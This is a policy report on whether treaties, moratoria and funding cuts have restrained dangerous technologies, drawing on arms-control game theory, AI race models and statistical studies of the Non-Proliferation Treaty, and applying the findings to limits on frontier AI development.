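# Can treaties or reduced investment restrain a dangerous technology? The evidence, and what it means for frontier AI

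## What it means to restrain a technology, and how one could tell

Technological restraint means that a government, company or laboratory develops, builds or uses less of a technology than it otherwise would. The usual motive is to protect soldiers, the public or the environment. For more than a century, governments have tried to restrain technologies, mostly weapons, by treaty. Scientists have sometimes declared voluntary stops to their own work, and funders have withdrawn money from whole fields. All of these methods are now under discussion for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people who have studied past attempts disagree about whether they work.

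Sceptics of restraint point first to competition. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over AI companies, explains that a company that pauses alone may lose years of work and its place at the front without making the world safer, because its rivals carry on. Countries face the same problem. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and rejects a harsher version of this argument, in which rivals race ahead on capability while freely using the safety research of whoever slows down. But rivals have sometimes managed to check on each other. *Who Can Say No?* also gives the example of the Cold War superpowers, which agreed in 1987 to open missile bases to inspectors from the other side.

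Those who are more hopeful about restraint point to weapons that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they gave up. The physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Maas thinks people underrate restraint because dangerous weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember, while unbuilt weapons get little mention in histories. He thinks readers who do learn of an unbuilt weapon tend to assume it would never have worked.

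Some technologies, though, are absent because they would not have worked, or not well enough to be profitable. Maas's list includes the electric car, which he says lost its early share of the American market because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Poor batteries would explain the decline at least as well. The research group AI Impacts keeps a similar list of tempting technologies that people did not pursue, and it marks several entries as cases it has not investigated, including the periods of low interest in AI known as AI winters. An absent technology may have been restrained, but to show that it was, one has to know exactly what somebody limited and what would have happened if they had not.

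### What a limit can act on

A limit can act on a technology's research, production, quantity, spread to new owners, or use. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds agreements across this range. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty tries to keep the underlying technology from spreading to states that lack it. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid members to develop, produce or stockpile weapons that any industrial country knows how to make. Arms-limitation treaties allow production but cap the quantity. Other agreements restrict only how armies may use their weapons in war.

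Restraining one of these can leave another untouched, so a claim that a treaty worked should specify what it restrained. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes the terms of the SALT agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1970s. The first agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles but did little to stop either side from improving the missiles. The second required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it permitted a 40 percent rise, by 1985, in land-based missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. With cruise missiles added, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both governments could therefore comply with the launcher limit while adding warheads.

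### Whom a limit binds

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that join, and it applies to a company or laboratory only when a government turns it into domestic rules. A moratorium is a declared temporary stop, usually without legal force. It applies to the people who declare it, and their main reasons to comply are their reputation and the expectation that colleagues will do the same.

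A funding cut binds nobody, so researchers who lose a grant can continue if they find money elsewhere. The funder may have made the cut because it was disappointed or short of money, not because it was worried about danger. This report still considers funding cuts because they can leave less of a technology in the world than there would otherwise have been.

Of these, only the treaty has the force of law, but CNAS found that legal status had little or no bearing on whether arms control succeeded. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while members of the Australia Group have complied with an informal 1985 arrangement on exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons.

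### What would have happened anyway

Suppose that ten states sign a ban on a weapon and none of them has it ten years later, but nine of them never wanted it. Those nine had no design, no budget and no enemy against whom it would have been useful. They would have gone without it anyway, so counting all ten states as successes would overstate what the ban achieved. The ban could only have made a difference in the tenth state, which had a design and a budget, and even that state might have dropped the project because of its cost.

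The counterfactual is what would have happened without the treaty, moratorium or cut. A selection effect can distort an observer's estimate of it, because those who accept a limit are often those who would have held back anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, explains this with a badly designed medical trial. Doctors let sick and healthy people choose whether to take a new drug, then compare the health of those who did and those who didn't. Mostly the sick will have chosen the drug, so the comparison mixes up the effects of the drug and the illness. Proper trials avoid this by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign states to treaties that way.

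Von Stein's real case is Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. She used records of up to 133 member states between 1967 and 1997 and aligned the countries by the year they signed. The share that imposed restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent about four years before signature. Most of the improvement that a naive comparison would credit to the legal promise therefore came before countries made it. IMF staff encouraged countries to remove restrictions before signing, which helps explain the pattern. Timing alone does not quite settle whether the treaty had an effect, because a government may remove restrictions in order to qualify, in which case the treaty caused some of the change before signature.

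States choose what a treaty contains as well as whether to join it, which is another source of selection bias. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her own orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the promises were easy to keep. Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's "depth" instead, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

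Measuring a treaty's depth requires estimating what would have happened without it, and every such estimate is rough. Downs and colleagues suggest assuming either that the situation on the day of signature would have persisted or that the trend of the previous years would have continued, and they admit that both methods are crude. The START agreement on long-range nuclear weapons shows how badly they can mislead. It cut missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. Those cuts look deep compared with the earlier trend, but that trend was the Soviet Union's, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time the cuts took effect.

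Comparing treaty members with non-members can also understate a ban's effect. If the ban stigmatizes a weapon everywhere, states outside the treaty may drop it too.

### Three tests for a limit

Judging a treaty, moratorium or funding cut therefore means asking whether development was slower than it would otherwise have been, whether the work moved elsewhere, and how long the limit lasted.

Researchers on pollution treaties have put the question about slowing into numbers. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000) compares what happened under a treaty with two other quantities, the level expected without it and the level that would be best for all the countries taken together. For a pollutant, the score is

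(level without the treaty − actual level) ÷ (level without the treaty − best level).

If countries would have emitted 100 units without a treaty, emitted 80 with it, and would have done best at 40, the treaty's score is the reduction achieved (20) divided by the reduction needed (60), or one third. A treaty that every member fully obeys scores zero if emissions would have been 80 anyway. By this method, two treaties on air pollution that crosses European borders both helped but fell well short of the best level. There are no agreed figures for the best level for weapons or AI, so the score is mainly useful there as a way of thinking about a treaty's effect.

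Restricted work can move to another funder, another country or a technique outside the rules. This displacement can cancel the effect of a limit that looks successful on its own terms. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas in canisters, and as CNAS recounts, Germany used that gap in its early gas attacks of the First World War. Counting only the gas shells used in those attacks would have made the ban look successful.

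Some limits last only until the technology or the politics changes, but a short-lived limit can still be useful. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis, treats restraint today as a way to keep options open. If people learn in the meantime that a technology is too dangerous, they can still stop, whereas a technology already in the world is hard to take back. The value of a temporary limit therefore depends on whether people use the time to learn more about the technology.

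The three tests bear on whether restraint is possible, not whether it is wise, so a limit could pass all of them and still have been a mistake. The same analysis concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because the more powerful systems that followed had taught people a great deal and had not caused significant harm.

### How frontier AI is made

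Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer adjusts these weights step by step while it processes enormous amounts of text and other data. The developer then runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Only a few factories make nearly all the high-end chips. Limits on building models therefore look easier to apply than limits on using them.

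Few organisations can work on this scale. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries, but the United States has far more computing power, or compute, than China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American technology companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computers rented abroad. The developers with the most compute were probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, that Anthropic probably has more than a million, and that all five developers together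 have less than half of the world's working total.

AI companies need money for chips and researchers. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating costs (Reuters, *Anthropic's IPO filings*, 2026), and a further $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). The funds come from paying customers, investors such as Amazon and Google, and lenders who finance chips that the company then rents. No single funder could cut off the field's funding the way a ministry can close a research programme. Companies also spend heavily on hiring. In late 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages.

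Methods are harder to contain than chips. Researchers publish them or take them to new employers. Some developers also release their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are easy to copy because even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Better methods also reduce the need for hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. At the threefold rate, a training run that occupies 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 of the same chips in two years; at the sixtyfold rate, it would need fewer than 30. The range is so wide that a cap on chips might constrain developers for many years or hardly at all.

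Developers know that methods leak. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded from internal records that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic blacked out much of the explanation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, gave two reasons for this, commercial secrecy and the concern that the details might show competitors how to speed up too.

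## Game theory: when rivals can hold to a limit

Anthropic's fear of showing competitors how to speed up is an example of an old problem. Each rival might accept a limit if it could count on the others to keep to it, but each would gain by being the only one to break it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when such a limit can last.

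### The arms race as a repeated game

In a simple game, two rivals decide in each period whether to hold back or race. A side's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both hold back and P if both race, with T > R > P. A side that holds back while its rival races does worst. If they face this choice only once, racing gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does. So both race and get P, although both would have preferred R. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

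When rivals meet repeatedly, a side that cheats risks losing the other's future cooperation. Suppose each side holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races permanently. Discovering cheating takes L periods. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a side puts on the next period compared with this one. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects the agreement to collapse anyway, has a low d.

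Holding back for ever earns R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating earns T for L periods and P after that:

T × (1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + P × d^L/(1 − d).

The limit holds if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side shrinks as cheating takes longer to discover, because a later punishment counts for less today, and the right side grows with the temptation to cheat.

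With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival discovers cheating after six periods, the left side is 0.53 and the limit holds. If discovery takes seven periods, the left side is 0.48 and the limit fails. The total payoff is 30 for holding back, 28.7 for cheating that is discovered after six periods, and 30.9 for cheating discovered after seven.

These numbers are invented, and a period could be a month or a year, but they show what makes a limit fragile. If T rises from 5 to 9, the rivals have to discover cheating within two periods instead of six. If T stays at 5 but d falls to 0.8, they have three periods to discover it. The limit is easier to hold if the race would be worse for both, since lowering P from 1 to 0 gives them eight periods.

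This assumes that the injured side can still respond when it finds out. Suppose instead that a cheat needs K periods to build a lead that nobody can reverse, and that K is shorter than L. The cheat collects T for K periods and a victor's payoff, W, in every period after that. P is no longer part of the sum, so threatening a fiercer race afterwards has no effect. If W is at least as large as R, cheating beats holding back, however patient the two sides are.

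A limit on a technology that could give one side outright victory therefore depends on the response window, the time rivals have to answer a breakout after they detect it. Faster detection and slower breakouts both lengthen this window. A limit can also hold if winning is worth less than mutual restraint (W < R), for instance because the technology might ruin the winner too.

### What enemies have in common

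The game has a cooperative outcome only because both sides prefer R to P. If every gain for one side were an equal loss for the other, they would have nothing to agree about. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that the Cold War superpowers did have interests in common. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes three: avoiding a war that neither wanted, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and making any war that did break out less violent. They thought the superpowers could pursue these interests without a treaty, either by one side acting first or by the two reaching an unspoken understanding.

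By 1961, most people already accepted that enemies might bargain over something. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains that Schelling and Halperin surprised them by arguing that enemies had common interests in military policy itself. Their main example was surprise attack. If each side's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, whoever fires first gains a great deal, and a peaceful government may strike because it fears that the other is about to. Both are safer if neither can disarm the other, so a state might even want its enemy's missiles to be well protected.

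Jervis also shows where the argument is weak. It fits a war that starts from mutual fear, as many people think the First World War did. But Britain tried to reassure Germany in the 1930s and war came anyway, because the German government wanted conquest. A state facing such a rival may prefer to keep the rival's missiles vulnerable. In terms of the game, the disagreement is about whether the other side mainly wants to escape P, as a frightened government does, or to get T, as an aggressive one does.

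### When inspection is itself a threat

If agreements fail because cheating is discovered too late, it seems that enough inspectors could solve the problem by exposing it at once, and both sides would save the cost of arming. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments so seldom make such agreements, when military spending took up about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016.

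In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. In each period the watcher either offers terms on the disputed issue or takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs money and may fail, but if it succeeds, the balance of power shifts and the watcher has to offer better terms. A watcher that expects this may prefer to act early. A deal would spare both sides these costs, and the watcher can pass on part of the saving as a reward for not arming.

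The reward deters cheating if, leaving aside the discount for time,

chance of exposure × value the deal saves ≥ chance of success × gain from new weapons − cost of arming.

This sets a minimum for how much one state must be able to see of what the other is doing. Sometimes spies and satellites provide enough information that the two sides don't need inspectors. When they don't, the state being monitored has to let inspectors in.

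There is also a maximum amount of inspection that a country can safely allow. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles learn how the base is defended, what else it holds and where an attacker should aim. Past some point, the inspecting country knows so much that attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. Suppose that inspectors need to visit 40 percent of a country's bases to be convincing, but that the country is safe only while they visit fewer than 30 percent. Then no amount of inspection satisfies both governments, even if neither intends to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They show in an appendix that the same result holds when both states can arm.

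Without the trade-off, their model always allows a deal, even when one state could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. The repeated game gave a different result for breakouts that win outright because it fixes the payoffs, whereas here the watcher can offer concessions in return for restraint. Under perfect inspection, the watcher sees a breakout as soon as it begins and is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement. Until then, both sides save the cost of arming. This is some comfort to supporters of treaties, but it requires inspection that reveals cheating at once and nothing else of military value.

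Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms competitions. In one, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Its leader, Saddam Hussein, had reason to fear inspections because the United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Their evidence does not establish this, because the United States was already backing coups and may have wanted more than disarmament.

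Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty expected to learn of any new one soon, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. The supervision of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had shown that intrusive inspection could work, but Britain would not accept it at home. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

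The third competition is the Cold War. Talks on medium-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials eventually decided they could not accept themselves. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive visits but narrowly limited access to missile factories, where a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Jervis credits the progress of those years much more to political change inside the Soviet Union than to new techniques. Both explanations can be right, because how dangerous an inspection looks depends partly on who is in power.

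According to Coe and Vaynman, these three competitions account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very large arms races, though the figure does not measure how much of the spending a solution would have prevented.

### Why some technologies are easier to limit

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear bomb fuel with a ban on turning that fuel into bombs. Inspectors could check the ban on making fuel at a few large plants, but to check the ban on building bombs they would have to enter many military bases.

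Almost all weapons technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses. A treaty's prospects depend on how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and on how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the versions look alike, and when the technology is widely used, they also learn more about military and commercial activities the treaty doesn't cover.

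In this way, long-range missiles became easier to limit. In 1964 a proposed freeze failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow rejected the inspections Washington wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets still left from well-known launch centres, and satellites had improved. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

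The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspecting them reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. That helps explain why so many states let international inspectors in under the non-proliferation treaty. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections would lead to industrial espionage, but not that they would expose the country's other defences.

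In contrast, by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and companies had come to rely on satellites for many kinds of work. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. During the first round, Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a full ban, and that the inspections needed to try would reveal too much.

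Cyber weapons and drones have the same two problems as satellites, and no treaty limits either. Biological weapons have these problems too, and although the Biological Weapons Convention covers them, it has no inspection system. The pattern is suggestive, but anyone classifying technologies in hindsight already knows which negotiations failed, and this could bias the classification.

Military AI also looks hard to limit. The software that gives a system its military purpose may resemble civilian software, and both armies and companies are building AI into their other systems. Governments could instead agree to limit conduct, such as by ruling out certain attacks, but they would then learn of a violation only after the damage. Training frontier models is somewhat easier to monitor because it requires chips, which inspectors can count. Whether inspectors could count them without exposing commercial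 and military secrets depends on the methods they use.

### How dangerous is the race itself?

The repeated game takes P, the payoff when everyone races, as given. Models of technology races try to explain what determines it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster.

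All the teams also share one level of enmity, which measures how much they mind losing to each other. At the highest level, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster at that level, calculated from the model's formulas, when skill ranges from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
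| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

This race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and when the teams know more about skill. Teams that know nothing about skill cannot tell whether cutting corners would win them the race, so they cut fewer. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk sharply, from 60 to 20 percent for five teams without this knowledge.

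Adding teams can either raise or lower the risk. When skill matters far more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own skill, mainly the weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With skill ranging from 0 to 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their two-state model, a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state half a point ahead wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win the race.

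Luck also changes the finding about information. States that can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart, which gives the one behind little reason to gamble, or that they are nearly level, in which case they may cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, secrecy becomes safer when decisiveness reaches 6, a level at which a half-point lead wins about 95 percent of the time. The risk grows if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

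The model fits some episodes of the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States thought it was behind, so it built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans, although the Soviet Union had no such lead. They give one historical example for each of four combinations of secrecy and closeness, and these examples illustrate the model more than they test it.

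For frontier AI, much depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high where the next technology builds on the last. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away and warned against hype. Developers now have a much clearer idea of how to make the next model better than the last, which would suggest that decisiveness is higher.

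A dangerous race can also make a limit easier to keep. The risk of disaster lowers P, so the rivals have more to lose if an agreement collapses. It also lowers W, the prize for a successful breakout. These effects depend on the government tempted to cheat believing that the danger is real. If it thinks its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down, it will be as tempted as before.

A rival can also accept a limit in exchange for other technology. *The IAEA Solution* models competition between a leader and a laggard, who can make a pact in which the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both can find the pact worth keeping even without an outside enforcer. The pact resembles the non-proliferation treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civil nuclear power.

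### Where real governments differ from the players

These models treat each player as a single decision-maker, but parts of a government can act against its leaders' wishes. Jervis recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer had an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. A government can likewise sign a limit in good faith while one of its own laboratories or ministries works around it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, notes that military planners, scientists and political leaders in the same government also understand the uncertainties of the race differently.

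Real players also don't know each other's payoffs. Washington misread Saddam Hussein's reasons for refusing inspection. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A single government can also have several aims. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that states negotiate for disarmament, for stability or for advantage, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A side that signs to gain an advantage may drop the treaty when the advantage runs out, even if the other side has complied.

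Two-player models leave out third parties, but Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. An outsider that keeps racing also makes restraint less rewarding. If it lowers R from 3 to 2 in the worked example, the two members must detect cheating within two periods instead of six. When an agreement has many members, racing is a clumsy way to punish a cheater because it also hurts those who complied.

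The repeated game also assumes that punishment follows discovery. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, L should include the time a government spends deciding to respond. But a government that responds too readily may end the agreement over a false alarm. If this had a 5 percent chance of happening in each period, holding back in the worked example would be worth about 24 instead of 30.

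Even when the condition holds, so that a limit could last, the rivals may not agree to one. If each expects the other to race for ever, racing is its best reply, and this outcome is as stable as mutual restraint. We also can't calculate how often real rivals meet the condition, because nobody observes T, R, P or d directly, and L becomes known only for cheats who get caught. Nor can we estimate it from the case studies, because Coe and Vaynman chose large and famous arms races. Estimating how often limits change behaviour requires records of many treaties, including the obscure ones.

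## Statistical studies: did treaties change what states did?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best test among arms treaties. It has been in force since 1970, almost every state belongs to it, and researchers have tried many times to measure whether membership changes what a state does.

### The bargain and the record

The NPT treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire them and gets help with civil nuclear power in return. These states must also accept safeguards, checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Each state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors visit to confirm that none is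 missing.

For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked sites that governments declared. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes what they missed in Iraq, a member of the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces found a secret programme with a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The agency then committed itself to looking for undeclared sites as well. In 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol, which strengthens safeguards for the states that accept it, now more than 130. The agency still largely missed a site in Syria that Israel bombed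 in 2007.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. No state has produced a nuclear weapon while it was subject to the NPT and its safeguards. Israel probably had its first weapons before the treaty took effect. India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty and dismantled them before joining in 1991. North Korea cheated as a member, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

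Optimists attribute this record to the treaty. They argue that inspections make cheating riskier, and that companies running nuclear power plants have a reason to press their government to comply because a breach could cut off their supplies. Pessimists reply that this is the selection effect again: most members never wanted the bomb, so their restraint led them to join the treaty rather than resulting from it.

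### Comparing similar states

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove the selection effect. Their data cover 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They first estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties in general, based on the other international agreements it had joined. They used this estimate, along with other facts about the state, to estimate how likely it was to be in the NPT in a given year. Then they paired observations of members with observations of non-members that had been about equally likely to belong. If two states each had a 60 percent chance of being members and only one was, a difference in their behaviour is better evidence about the treaty's effect than a difference between states as unlike as Denmark and Pakistan.

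CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a sequel by the same writer, estimates that a state had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 percent chance inside it. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that members were less likely to acquire a weapon.

The pairing removes the selection effect only if it accounts for what each government wanted, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it. A treaty with no effect could produce the same figures. In an invented example, ambitious states pursue weapons in 10 percent of years and all others in 0.5 percent, whether or not they are members. If 65 percent of non-members but only 7 percent of members are ambitious, the rates are about 6.7 percent for non-members and 1.2 percent for members. For hidden ambition to explain the whole gap, states that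 looked equally likely to join would have to differ enormously in their wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found in their own checks that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their conclusion.

Other researchers' results are less clear. Fuhrmann and Lupu tallied 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Those seven don't show that the treaty had no effect, because so few states have ever sought the bomb that a study can easily miss a real one. Nuclear programmes are also secret, so researchers disagree about when they began and ended, and changing the dates of a few can change a study's conclusion.

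CSIS argues that even perfect records might not settle the question. A country that never wanted the bomb may join to gain technology and the good opinion of others. Another may want the bomb but join under pressure from its allies, then find that inspectors obstruct its efforts. In a third, new leaders may regret their predecessors' decision to join, but leaving would reveal their plans. All three appear in the data as members, and each has an incentive to claim that it never wanted a weapon. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call such problems fundamentally unidentified questions, because no possible experiment would answer them.

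Iran is the most informative of these countries because its leaders changed after it joined the treaty, so the people who joined were not the people who wanted the weapon. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the shah. The IAEA and Western governments believe that the Islamic Republic, which replaced him in 1979, ran an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran has stayed in the treaty and has not built a bomb. Selection explains little of that, but sanctions, sabotage and the threat of attack may also have restrained Iran.

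### American protection as a rival explanation

Many of the states that could have built a bomb were allies of the United States. *The Perils of Pausing AI* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026), an opinion piece against an NPT-style treaty for AI, argues that most of them held back because they trusted Washington to defend them, while Israel went ahead because American support was uncertain. The piece also counts four countries that acquired the bomb after the NPT was ratified as evidence that the treaty failed. That count is unfair to the treaty because Israel started earlier and India and Pakistan never joined, but the point about allies has better support.

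Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that a security guarantee, a promise by a stronger state to defend a weaker one, significantly reduced the weaker state's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. Selection can bias simple comparisons here too, in either direction. They will understate the effect of guarantees if the United States protects the states in most danger, which are also the most tempted by a bomb, and overstate it if the United States protects only states willing to give up the bomb.

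A security guarantee was not always enough. Ladha's *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) finds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way towards nuclear weapons between 1961 and 1979, despite American protection. The United States therefore used pressure as well. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* notes that Washington pushed allies to make firm non-proliferation commitments, with varying success. The NPT was the obvious commitment to ask for. South Korea ratified it in 1975, when Washington was pressing Seoul to abandon a secret weapons programme.

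In such a case the treaty and the pressure are hard to separate. The NPT has no penalties of its own, but CSIS points out that inspections give other governments the information they need to decide when to impose sanctions or threaten force. In 2003, for instance, IAEA reports described an Iranian programme that outsiders had known little about. If inspections matter only when somebody acts on the findings, and pressure works best when those applying it know what to target, there is no good way to say what share of the restraint each produced.

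American and Soviet pressure may also explain why the treaty exists. Coe and Vaynman argued in a 2015 paper that the superpowers colluded to keep nuclear weapons from others, including their own allies. But the treaty outlasted that arrangement. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. This suggests that the treaty could last without cooperation between two superpowers. It is weaker evidence that the treaty could last without a powerful sponsor, because American influence was at its height in those years.

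### The treaty under strain

Fuhrmann and Lupu's data stop in 2000, and the conditions that made the treaty effective may not have lasted. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the treaty's prospects, argues that it has relied on leadership by the great powers to adapt its rules and punish states that break them. Now that China and Russia are challenging the United States, more governments have to agree before rules can be changed or violators punished.

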